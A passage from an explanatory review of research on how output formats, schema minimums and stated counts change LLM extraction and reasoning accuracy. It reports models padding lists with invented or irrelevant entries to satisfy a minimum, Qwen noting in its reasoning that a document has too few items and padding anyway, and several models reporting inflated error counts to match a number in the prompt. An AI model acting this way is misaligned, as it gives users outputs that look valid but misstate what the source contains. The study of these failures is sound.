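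| Ray: Qwen2.5-1.5B, calendar entries | – | 91.5 | 48.0 |
| Fan: Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard mathematics | 89.3 | 88.7 | – |
| Fan: Claude Haiku 4.5, hard mathematics | 88.7 | 52.5 | – |
| Fan: GPT-4o-mini, hard mathematics | 62.3 | 34.3 | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues: Gemma-2-9B, school mathematics | – | 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | – | 85.3 | 88.3 |

#### Enforcement compared with a request

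Lee and colleagues found that requesting a format in the prompt lowered scores more than enforcing it during generation. When the prompt included the format's rules and examples, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. The request may have lowered scores by changing how much the models wrote. The formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most.

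Nguyen and colleagues agree that the request causes most of the loss, yet they find that enforcement usually improves accuracy. The two studies differ mainly in how they score answers. Lee and colleagues give credit for a correct answer even if the format is broken, but Nguyen and colleagues count any answer their program can't read as wrong, including valid JSON inside the code markers that chatbots often add. In an extreme case, Gemma scored zero without enforcement because the program could read only 0.2% of its answers. Qwen3-4B already produced readable JSON 97% of the time, and it gained only three points from enforcement.

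The stricter scoring would probably reverse the result in *The Format Tax* too, because enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. If valid and invalid outputs were equally likely to be correct, about 32% of the requested outputs and 51% of the enforced ones would be both valid and correct. This is a rough estimate from the averages, but it shows that the choice between requesting and enforcing a format depends heavily on whether a person or a program will read the answer.

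Ray's results are less favourable to enforcement. On the five tasks, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were valid and correct fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. In effect, enforcement replaced answers that a program would have rejected with wrong answers that it would accept. This can be worse when errors are serious, because a rejection at least alerts someone to the problem.

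In the calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a set of fields. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

Token blocking alone cannot explain this result, because all 200 of the model's answers were already valid without enforcement. If the grammar had permitted those answers, the software would have had almost nothing to block, and accuracy should have stayed about the same. Perhaps the prompts or settings differed, or the grammar was narrower than the validity check, for instance because it fixed the field order. The test shows that a particular system can fail badly while every output passes validation, but not that enforcement generally has this effect.

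Not all of Ray's small models lost accuracy with enforcement. SmolLM2-1.7B improved, because it followed the format poorly when the prompt only requested it. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, but often hurt models trained to follow instructions when the task was to generate text.

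#### Stronger models and simpler forms

Fan argues that requesting a format hurts performance when the problem already takes most of a model's capacity. Sonnet and Haiku did equally well on hard mathematics in free-form answers, but Sonnet needed far fewer tokens. When the prompt requested JSON, Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed, while Haiku's fell by 36 points.

Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, which 49% of its JSON answers reached. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and did not benefit from a higher one, so its loss must have another cause.

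The length of the form also mattered. Fan's main prompt used 1,774 characters to describe fields such as the known values, the approach and the checked steps. With a much shorter form that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as in free-form generation. This helps reconcile the study with *The Format Tax*, in which Lee and colleagues used similarly simple forms, allowed 8,192 tokens, and found no loss for Haiku 4.5.

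Lee and colleagues also found little or no loss in two other recent closed models when the prompt requested a format. But the evidence that strong models are unaffected is uncertain. In Fan's test, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, though the difference could be due to chance. When Fan later repeated Sonnet's test with the long form, the model scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in the online service but did not establish the cause.

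Enforcing a format can also worsen the results of a model that handles format requests well. GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell 59 points when software enforced XML, another machine-readable format. The model often put a phrase such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been, which the grammar allowed because it did not require a solution.

#### An enforced length and a blocked label

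Two further experiments by Nguyen and colleagues address omissions and invented items more directly. In the first, models again joined the last letters of four names, but the software required an answer of exactly four letters. One model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya" without the length requirement and "oyaa" with it. Requiring four letters raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the format alone made no difference.

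Here an exact count corrected omissions because four names always have four last letters. The person who wrote the rule knew the right number in advance, unlike someone who asks a model to list a patient's side effects.

The second experiment blocked the models' most likely answers. The prompt told four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The models still usually chose a word with the right meaning, because the permitted list contained one. The list in the customer-mood example, by contrast, has no substitute for "unclear".

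### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The studies broadly agree that the remedy is to let the model work out its answer in ordinary text before it has to follow a format. Lee and colleagues first asked for a free-form answer without mentioning a format, then asked the model in a second request to rewrite that answer in the required form. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Letting models reason in a hidden scratchpad helped in 43 comparisons but made results worse in 11.

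Fan obtained a similar benefit from a single prompt that told the model to think first and format later. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% in free-form generation. Reddy, Walker and colleagues combined a free draft with enforced constraints in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). A one-billion-parameter model solved 39.0% of school mathematics problems this way, up from 15.2% with ordinary constrained decoding.

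A second request takes more time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the second request by leaving the reasoning unconstrained and enforcing the format only once the model reaches its final answer. This was their most accurate method on school mathematics for almost every model. A simpler option is to put the reasoning field before the answer field, which prevents the model from answering before it reasons, as GPT-3.5 did.

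Having a model reason before it fills in a form does not help if the form has no place for the right answer. The model might correctly write that a ticket reveals nothing about the customer's mood, and then have to choose "mixed", "negative" or "positive" anyway. It might write that an email contains one request and still have to list three. The discrepancy would appear in the free-form text, but a program that reads only the completed form would miss it.

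## Asking for more items than a document contains

In an experiment by Barali and Paudel, Qwen3.5-9B turned an email with one request into a list of three ending in "Thanks, Alan". The minimum of three was shown to the model but not enforced, so it could have stopped after one entry.

The experiment measured how often models do this, whether the minimum is the cause, and how well the usual remedies work.

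### Documents, prompts and models

The 558 documents come from public datasets in which people had already marked the relevant items. They fall into nine sets: tasks agreed in meetings, requests in emails, purchases on receipts, skills in job advertisements, tools and fields of knowledge in job advertisements, medications in medical case reports, features discussed in reviews, people in Wikipedia sentences, and direct speech in novels. Each document contains 0 to 6 true items.

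Barali and Paudel cleaned the original labels using written rules, such as how to count a request that the sender makes twice. As a check, each of them counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the answer lists. One matched the list's count on 35 documents and the other on 38. Skills in job advertisements were the hardest to agree on.

The models received each document with eight kinds of prompt. Seven of them included a count, k, of 1, 3 or 5:

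- No count: an instruction such as "List all the requests", with a schema that sets no length.
- "Up to k": a limit in words, such as "List up to 3 requests."
- "Exactly k": a number in words, such as "Extract exactly 3 requests."
- Shown maximum: the "List all" instruction, with a maximum in the schema that the model could break.
- Shown minimum: the same, with a minimum instead.
- "Fewer is fine": the shown minimum, plus the sentence "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones."
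- Enforced minimum: the same prompt as the shown minimum, with software that blocks the closing bracket until the list has k entries.
- N/A option: the enforced minimum, with permission to write "N/A" where information is missing.

The researchers ran the eight main models, which have 0.8 billion to 32 billion parameters, on their own hardware. They ran six more models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2, on commercial services as a separate reference. All 14 have weights that anyone can download. The researchers left out Claude models because one had helped prepare the answer lists.

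Between a 60-document pilot and the full run, Barali and Paudel publicly registered their scoring rules and five main comparisons, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards. Their main measure was the difference in length between two lists that the same model wrote for the same document, one with a minimum shown in the prompt and one with no count, so mistakes the model makes in both cases cancel out.

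### The effect of a minimum

When a document had fewer than k true items, showing the model a minimum lengthened its list by 0.62 entries on average. The share of lists with more entries than true items, which the table calls "overlong", rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. The table combines the results for counts of 3 and 5.

| Prompt | Overlong lists (%) | True items omitted (%) | Omitted, without the smallest model (%) |
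|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5 | 17.0 | 9.9 |
| Shown maximum | 35.7 | 20.9 | 14.0 |
| "Up to k" | 42.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| "Exactly k" | 50.9 | 21.6 | 15.4 |
| Shown minimum | 55.4 | 18.2 | 9.8 |
| "Fewer is fine" | 31.0 | 24.3 | 18.4 |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| N/A option | 51.0 | 13.6 | 13.4 |

The first column covers only documents with fewer than k true items. The omission figures cover every document with at least one true item, including some with more than k, where a limit makes some omissions unavoidable. The last column is a new calculation from the paper's figures for each model. It excludes Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema. The scoring program could not read these answers and treated them as empty lists, which inflates the omissions in most rows.

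The additional entries did not recover items that the models had missed. Among the seven larger models, the omission rate was 9.9% with no count and 9.8% with a shown minimum.

Models often extract too much, so more than a third of the lists were overlong even when the prompt gave no count. To control for this, the researchers looked only at cases where a model had returned exactly the right number of entries without a count. When the prompt showed a minimum, 35.2% of those lists became overlong, compared with 5.0% when it showed a maximum. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, but it most clearly shows how a minimum affects a list that would otherwise have the right length.

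These figures don't show how often padding occurs in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose documents with few items, and schemas that set a minimum usually set it at one. A minimum of one is harmful only when a document contains nothing to list. On 105 such documents, models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time with no count, 42.3% with a shown minimum of one, and 82.4% with an enforced minimum of one. A schema that only requires a non-empty list can therefore lead a model to invent a task from an email that contains no requests.

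#### Differences between models

The next table gives the percentage of overlong lists for each main model, again on documents with fewer than k true items.

| Model | No count | Shown minimum | "Fewer is fine" | Enforced minimum | N/A option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30.9 | 24.9 | 34.0 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 55.1 | 60.4 | 46.9 | 94.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.3 | 44.8 | 18.0 | 92.7 | 47.2 |
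| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.1 | 60.9 | 42.2 | 91.6 | 43.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 50.2 | 67.7 | 32.7 | 97.2 | 24.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.9 | 64.2 | 39.3 | 71.8 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.4 | 62.5 | 16.0 | 85.6 | 29.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2 | 57.8 | 18.7 | 95.6 | 49.5 |

Gemma produced the fewest overlong lists when no count was given, but one of the highest shares of them when the schema showed a minimum. Its lists also grew the most, by 1.68 entries. A model that rarely lists too many items without a count can therefore still pad heavily when the schema sets a minimum.

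Six of the eight models clearly lengthened their lists. Qwen3.5-2B's results varied too much to be certain, and the apparent improvement in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, came from unreadable answers. Excluding Qwen3.5-0.8B, the share of overlong lists rose from 35.0% to 59.8%, so the overall result slightly understates the effect on the other models.

The models on commercial services also padded their lists, which grew by 0.28 to 2.39 entries, with the largest increase in DeepSeek V3.2. Three of the main models ran on both the researchers' hardware and a commercial service, and the effect was almost the same on each.

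The average increase also varied by type of item, from 0.07 entries for people in Wikipedia sentences to 1.54 for skills in job advertisements. One likely reason is that a sentence has few other names to copy, while a job advertisement has many phrases that could pass for skills.

### Minimums, maximums and other controls

A longer list might be a reaction to any number in the schema. Three of the researchers' comparisons argue against this explanation.

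Showing the model a minimum of k items lengthens its lists only when the document contains fewer than k true items. When the document contained at least k, the lists became 0.15 entries shorter and omissions did not change.

Raising the minimum from three to five for the same document added another 0.61 entries, or about 0.3 for each additional entry required. Models therefore responded to the size of the minimum, though they did not always meet it.

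Showing a maximum shortened lists by 0.49 entries compared with showing no count, and hardly changed how many were overlong. Lists with a minimum were 1.11 entries longer than lists with a maximum. That gap includes the decrease caused by the maximum as well as the increase caused by the minimum, so not all of it is padding.

Setting a maximum increased omissions from 9.9% to 14.0% among the seven larger models. Some of these omissions were unavoidable because the document contained more items than the maximum allowed.

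### What models put in the empty places

When a minimum was shown, the researchers' sorting program classified 62.9% of the surplus entries as grounded padding, like the sign-off in the email. On one receipt with a single purchase, Qwen3.5-9B filled the two remaining places with "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL".

A further 7.5% were fragments of true items. When asked for at least five pieces of direct speech from a passage that contained three, gpt-oss-20b split two of them in half. Such a list contains nothing false, but a program that counts its entries gets the wrong number.

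The program classified 29.5% of the surplus entries as invented. The researchers corrected this to 23.4% using entries they had labelled by hand. One medical case report mentioned three medications, but the schema required at least five. Ministral listed the three and added "coronary angiography contrast agent (if applicable)" and a similar entry for sedation during a biopsy. Both are plausible guesses about the patient's care, but neither was in the text.

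Inventions made up about the same share of surplus entries when there was no count, so a shown minimum seems to increase both kinds of error together. Under an enforced minimum, grounded padding rose to 79.6% of surplus entries and inventions fell to 9.9%. Multiplying these shares by the number of surplus entries gives about 2,600 inventions, compared with 5,400 when there was no count. The drop is surprising because enforcement made far more lists overlong. It may be partly because enforcement shortened some runaway lists. Qwen3.5-2B averaged nine surplus entries with no count and fewer than five under enforcement.

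Grounded padding matters because much of it passes the obvious safeguard, a program that checks that every entry occurs in the source document. Under a shown minimum, 46.6% of surplus entries appeared word for word in the source and so passed the check, and under an enforced minimum, 65.6% did. By contrast, the check let through fewer than 1% of inventions.

The check for exact wording also rejects correct answers. Only 80.6% of the entries that named true items passed, because models often reworded them slightly. The check is of little use for meetings, where the prompt asked for short summaries instead of quotations.

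In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) added one sentence to each of 45 cyberattack reports, mentioning a fake software vulnerability and stating that it had nothing to do with the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of reports, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5%. A check that the name appears in the source would have accepted these entries, but it can't establish whether an entry is the kind of thing the user asked for.

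### Is a padded list a mistake?

The fault arguably lies with whoever wrote the schema, since it required at least three entries and the model supplied three. Training may also encourage this behaviour. IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, gives credit for meeting demands such as mentioning a keyword at least three times.

Barali and Paudel accept that padding is partly a matter of following instructions. But the prompt also said "List all the requests", and for an email with one request the model cannot obey both instructions truthfully. They decided before the experiment that the request to list what is there should take priority, and they give three reasons:

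- The instruction concerns the document in hand, whereas someone usually writes a schema once for many documents, before seeing any of them.
- A short list is still correct, and a placeholder or note tells the reader that something is missing. A padded list passes every format check and is wrong.
- If the minimum took priority, any filler would be acceptable, including inventions.

The third reason seems the most persuasive. Someone who sets a minimum of three requests doesn't want "Thanks, Alan" listed as one of them, so the padded list meets the schema's literal requirement without serving its purpose.

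The objection is stronger when software enforces the minimum. The model then cannot end the list early, so the 90.1% figure for overlong lists largely reflects what the software required. Even so, each entry in these schemas was free text, so the model could still have written something like "none found". It marked a shortage of true items, in this way or with a note, in only 4.0% of lists.

The disagreement is only over whether to call the measured change in length a failure. Either way, a person who receives two tasks that nobody assigned has a problem.

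### Attempted fixes

The simplest remedy, and the researchers' first recommendation, is to remove the minimum count from the prompt when the document determines how many items there are. They also tested several ways to keep a count while reducing the errors it causes.

#### Telling the model that fewer is fine

Adding a sentence that allowed a shorter list cut the share of overlong lists from 55.4% to 31.0%, slightly below the rate when the prompt gave no count. Most of the models can therefore stop early when the prompt clearly permits it.

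The sentence also made models leave out more true items, even though it told them to list everything available. Omissions rose to 24.3%, from 17.0% when the prompt gave no count. Among the seven larger models, they nearly doubled, from 9.9% to 18.4%.

The models behind that average differed widely. Gemma returned almost to its original performance, with 16.0% overlong lists and 7.9% of true items omitted. Olmo's share of overlong lists fell to 18.7%, but it omitted 34.6% of true items, three times as many as with no count. Qwen3.5-27B still padded 42.2% of its lists. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K3 and two other models on commercial services also still wrote longer lists than with no count. Anyone who has to keep a minimum would need to test this sentence on the model they plan to use.

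#### Asking for "up to k"

Lists were overlong 42.7% of the time when the prompt asked for "up to three requests", even though that wording permits a list of one. The figure was 34.5% with no count and 50.9% with "exactly k".

A stated number brings list lengths closer to it, so a request for three items cuts a list of twelve to three and extends a list of one to three. Both wordings made lists shorter on average, which hides the lists that grew. The researchers therefore report the share of overlong lists alongside the average change in length.

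A maximum shown in the schema means the same as "up to k" but hardly increased padding. Some of the difference may come from the instruction, because the prompts with counts in words replaced "List all the requests", whereas those with a maximum in the schema kept it.

"Up to k" had the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.60 compared with 0.53 for no count, so the researchers suggest using it. The advantage seems to come largely from models that otherwise write very long lists, such as Qwen3.5-2B, whose surplus fell from nine entries per list to just over four. With Gemma, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-20b, "up to k" increased omissions and slightly increased surplus entries, so there is little reason to use it with those models if the aim is a complete and accurate list.

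#### Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum

When the prompt enforced a minimum number of items, 90.1% of lists were overlong. Allowing the model to write "N/A" in places it could not fill reduced this to 51.0%, which was still worse than giving no count.

The two smallest models barely used the "N/A" option. Ministral used it often, and its overlong lists fell from 97.2% to 24.3%, but its omissions rose from 9.9% to 29.4%. It seems to have written "N/A" in many places where a true item belonged. The tradeoff was better for Gemma, whose overlong lists fell from 85.6% to 29.9% while its omissions rose from 4.2% to 7.3%.

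Allowing "N/A" worked best when the prompt required at least one item, the most common case in practice. On documents with nothing to list, it reduced the share of answers containing at least one entry from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the share when the prompt gave no count. A developer who cannot remove a rule against empty lists can therefore avoid much of the harm by allowing "N/A".

#### Sending the list back

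Software often checks a model's answer against the schema and, if the answer fails, sends it back to the model for correction. The *Retry Mechanisms* documentation for Instructor, a library that does this, includes an example message that lists the validation errors and ends, "Please fix these errors and ensure the response is valid." The documentation gives the default number of retries as zero, so a developer has to turn the feature on.

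For the email with one request, a truthful list of one would fail the check. The model would then receive an error message that its list was too short, with an instruction to fix it. Barali and Paudel tested this by sending lists with fewer than k entries back to the model once, along with the validation error. The table covers documents that actually contained fewer than k items.

| Model | Overlong before the retry (%) | Overlong after the retry (%) |
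|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.0 | 69.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.0 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.2 | 44.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 21.5 | 81.6 |

Before the retry, most of these lists were below the minimum length because the model had not padded them. The automatic check sent them back for correction but accepted the padded lists, because those already satisfied the schema. The researchers did not test a retry message that also told the model it could return fewer items.

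*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) describes a similar problem when a model reviews work for errors. A second round that asked for new errors raised the number of real errors found from 2.64 to 3.03 per piece of work, but false findings rose from 5.23 to 8.47. Once the easy errors had been found, asking for more produced mainly speculation.

#### Letting the model think first

Qwen3.5-9B produced overlong lists more often with its reasoning mode on. When it was shown a minimum number of items, between 81% and 83% of its lists were overlong, compared with 43% to 47% with the mode off. Kimi K3 also padded more with reasoning on. Gemma's lists did not get longer on average, though slightly more of them were overlong. Reasoning might have been expected to help a model notice that an email has only one request, since reasoning before formatting improved accuracy on mathematics problems.

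In 88% to 89% of Qwen's padded answers, the reasoning included a phrase indicating that the document had too few items. The researchers searched for such phrases and did not read every passage. If the search is roughly accurate, miscounting explains little of the padding, because Qwen usually wrote that there were too few items and then filled the list anyway.

#### Using padding to reduce omissions

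Padding might be acceptable if the longer list also included more of the true items, because readers can spot a surplus entry more easily than an omission. The researchers therefore suggest enforcing a minimum number of items when recall matters most, since doing so reduced omissions from 17.0% to 8.6%.

Most of this improvement came from one model. Enforcement made Qwen3.5-0.8B's answers readable, which cut its omissions from 66.7% to 15.6%. Among the other seven models, omissions fell only from 9.9% to 7.6%, and Ministral's rose. For a model that already produces readable lists, enforcing a minimum improves recall slightly but adds a lot of padding.

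### Stated error counts and closed models

*Padding to k* tested only open-weight models, but companies often use closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to extract information. Some evidence suggests that closed models pad less. In a similar test by Usman, GPT-5.5 filled a required list with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials.

The results of a proofreading experiment were less reassuring for some models. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six closed models 123 short passages by learners of English. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. One prompt asked whether there were any errors. Others stated an exact number of errors, which was either the annotator's count, two more or two fewer.

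The high error count stated in the prompt was four above the low one. When given the high count, the two GPT models and two Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors, although the passages were the same. They repeated the inflated number exactly in at least 93% of cases. The two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.2 and 0.1, but these models reported too few errors whichever number the prompt gave, so their stability doesn't show that they judged the text better.

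In one passage with four annotated errors, GPT-4o found only the word "theirselves" when it was given no count. When told there were six errors, it reported six, but the five it added included none of the other three annotated errors. Four of the additions were about spaces before punctuation marks, and the fifth was about an unnecessary article.

Yang describes the spaces as non-existent and the additions as inventions, but the text that the models received may have contained odd spaces. Claude Haiku 4.5 also flagged spacing in a different passage when the prompt set no count. If the spaces were there, the four entries were closer to grounded padding, because they pointed to something real that was not a grammatical error. Either way, asking for more errors did not help GPT-4o find the ones it had missed.

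Even when the prompt gave the correct number of errors, the models were only slightly better at choosing which ones to correct. In a second test on 83 of the passages, Yang compared the models' corrections with those of two human annotators. Stating the true count raised the score for reporting the right number by 0.22 on average. The score for making the right corrections, which gives precision more weight than recall, rose by only 0.04. Similarly, in the radiotherapy experiment, a roughly correct range made lists the right length without adding more of the true side effects.

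Unlike a minimum in a schema, which is a demand, "this text contains exactly six errors" is a claim about the text, and a model could reasonably treat it as evidence from someone who has already checked. Yang's results show that a stated number strongly influences several closed models, but they don't establish how those models would respond to a schema minimum.

### Asking for fewer items than exist

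A count can also be too low. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in a passage when Yang gave it no count, but only two when told that the passage contained two. It was right to drop some of the 11, such as the complaints about spacing, but it also dropped the misspelling "intesively".

When a limit is lower than the number of true items, it matters which ones the model leaves out. Barali and Paudel recorded where each omitted item first appeared in its document. For documents with more than k true items, the table gives the percentage omitted.

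| Place of the true item in the document | "Up to k" | Shown maximum | Shown minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 28.6 | 25.9 | 19.1 |
| 2nd | 45.0 | 36.1 | 18.1 |
| 3rd | 47.9 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| 4th | 48.5 | 41.7 | 16.4 |
| 5th | 56.4 | 47.9 | 19.1 |
| 6th or later | 49.4 | 48.5 | 14.0 |

With a limit, models were more likely to keep the first item than the second. These two rows can be compared directly because every document with more than k items has at least two. The later rows cover fewer, longer documents, so the rise in those rows may partly reflect how many items the limit excluded. The experiment did not measure the importance of the items, but an urgent request at the end of an email would be more likely to be omitted than a trivial one at the start.

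Asking for a minimum number of items did not have this effect. Models that had to list at least one request listed more than one when there were more, and they were no more likely to omit later items than earlier ones.

A limit can still help when a model lists far too many items. Qian asked models to read long reports on cyberattacks and extract the vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. GLM-5.3-Flash returned 15.1 per report on average, while the answer key had at most two. With a hard cap of three, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision rose from 0.060 to 0.381. If the model had listed three every time, its precision could not have exceeded two thirds, because at most two could be correct.

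Yet the model's average F1 per report rose only from 0.219 to 0.226. The precision figure pools the entries from all reports, so a few very long lists can dominate it, while the average gives each report equal weight. The cap probably removed many wrong entries from the longest lists without helping the model choose the right vulnerability in a typical report. Qian concludes that the cap limits quantity but does not correct the mismatch between what the model extracts and what the key lists as correct.

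Telling the models to extract only the main entities in each report addressed that mismatch more directly. This instruction raised average F1 for the groups behind the attacks by 0.11 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.17 with GLM-5.3-Flash, more than the cap did, but it made almost no difference for vulnerabilities.

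## Asking for a set number of items from the model's own knowledge

When a document contains fewer items than requested, a model can pad its list with other text from it. A question such as "What are the side effects of this drug?" often comes without a document, so the model has to draw every entry from what it learned in training.

Models still have difficulty recalling a whole list this way. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models 9,045 questions, such as which college sports teams went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Each question had three to ten answers in a Wikipedia table. Without extended reasoning, the best model had an F1 below 0.37. Every model did much better when the prompt included the Wikipedia page, so the main difficulty was recalling the answers, not arranging them in a list.

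### Why later items are less reliable

A model tends to start with the items it is most likely to get right. As the list grows, it has to add items that are less likely to be correct, so precision falls.

Suppose a model can produce ten possible side effects of a drug. In the order the model lists them, their chances of being true are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The expected number of true side effects is the sum of these chances, whether or not the side effects tend to occur together.

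The first five chances add up to 4.10, so a list of five has an expected precision of 4.10/5, or 0.82. All ten add up to 5.50, so a list of ten has an expected precision of 0.55. On average, the second five entries add 1.4 true items and 3.6 wrong ones.

### When to stop

Whether those 1.4 true items are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let B be the harm from an omission, C the harm from a wrong item, and p the probability that the next item is true.

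- Leaving the item out costs B if it is true, so the expected cost is pB.
- Including it costs C if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C.

Including the item is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pB, which means that p is greater than C/(B + C).

If an omission is four times as bad as a wrong item, the threshold is 0.2. The model should list the first eight side effects and stop before the ninth, which has a 0.15 chance of being correct. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the list should have six entries. If a wrong item is four times as bad as an omission, the threshold is 0.8 and the list should have three.

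The last column below gives the expected penalty when each omission adds 4 points and each wrong item adds 1, assuming that the ten candidates include every true side effect.

| Items listed | Expected true items | Expected precision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 11.50 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.82 | 6.50 |
| 6 | 4.65 | 0.78 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 5.25 | 0.66 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 0.55 | 4.50 |

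The threshold applies to the next item's chance of being true, not to the precision of the whole list. The list with the lowest loss has an expected precision of 0.66, although its last entry has a one in four chance of being true. Requiring a precision of at least 0.8 would end the list at five entries and raise the loss from 3.75 to 6.50.

How bad each kind of error is can also differ between items. If omitting heart disease is 19 times as bad as mentioning it wrongly, the threshold for heart disease is 0.05, while a mild effect such as tiredness could keep a much higher threshold.

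#### Why one length does not suit every case

Suppose the candidates for a second drug are two well-known side effects, with chances of 0.95 and 0.90 of being correct, and six unlikely ones, with chances of 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. With the same penalties, the rule stops after two entries. Asking for eight would add, on average, half a true item and five and a half wrong ones.

Applying the rule to each drug separately gives a total expected loss of 5.90. The best single length for both drugs is six or seven entries, which gives a total of 8.90. Either length is too short for the first drug and too long for the second.

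#### The need for calibrated probabilities

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the items given a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for other values. Suppose a model gives an item a probability of 0.25, but only 10% of such items are true. The rule includes the item, for an expected loss of 0.9, although the expected loss from leaving it out is only 0.4.

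Research on whether models have such probabilities is mixed. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose work suggests that large models can often assess what they know, and Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who found that this did not hold for some popular open models. Even a model with good internal estimates may express them badly in words, so a model told to "include anything with at least a 20% chance" may not apply the rule correctly.

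### What happens when the known items run out

Ivgi and colleagues tested what models do when a prompt asks for more answers than exist. They wrote 95 trivia questions with no more than 15 answers each and presented each question as a list of 25 answers. One prompt began, "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although the rings have only five colors.

Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, almost always gave correct answers first, then wrong ones, and finally repeats of earlier answers. The other models, from the OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, followed the same general order. Larger models repeated themselves less and gave more wrong answers, which are harder to notice than repeats. For questions about people who did not exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in the smallest Pythia models to over 30% in larger ones.

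The false number in the prompt was not the only cause. When the researchers removed it, larger Pythia models still averaged more wrong answers per list than smaller ones (6.2 compared with 2.9). Repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7. However, these models had learned only to continue text and rarely ended a list by themselves.

The researchers also told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. Nearly all of the models then gave more wrong answers. These models are all old now, and newer ones may respond better. In Barali and Paudel's experiment, for example, permission to return fewer items made most models pad their lists less, although those models could check a document.

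#### Longer biographies

Asking for more words has a similar but milder effect. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A program split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support. Its results matched human judgements 89% of the time.

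Precision was 94.5% for biographies of 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, the longest biographies contain almost five times as many correct facts as the shortest and almost nine times as many errors.

On the same assumption, precision is about 90% in the second hundred words and 89% in the next three hundred. It declines much more gently than in the side-effects example, probably because there is far more to say about a person's life than about a drug's side effects. In descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

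Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Early errors might lead to later ones.** The researchers put a false detail, such as a wrong birth date, in the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.
- **A long text might be harder to continue accurately.** The model wrote about a person's early life before writing 200 words about their career. Lengthening the first part from 100 to about 400 words lowered the precision of the second part only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
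- **The model might run out of facts it knows well.** The researchers compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

The third explanation fits the results best because it matches the order in which Ivgi and colleagues saw correct and wrong answers appear. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can inspect a model's store of facts, and it comes from only one model.

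#### Ten papers that must meet a condition

Listing the requested number of items can be harder when the prompt also restricts which items qualify. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the journal requirement excludes many of the papers a model can recall best. The prompt required the models to fill in every field and allowed no explanation.

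Each model answered with its reasoning mode on, and again with it off or at its lowest setting. Student annotators then looked up all the papers. The percentages in the table are out of the 250 entries in each condition. The last row is 100% minus the three error rates, and the entries it counts may still contain smaller mistakes, such as wrong page numbers.

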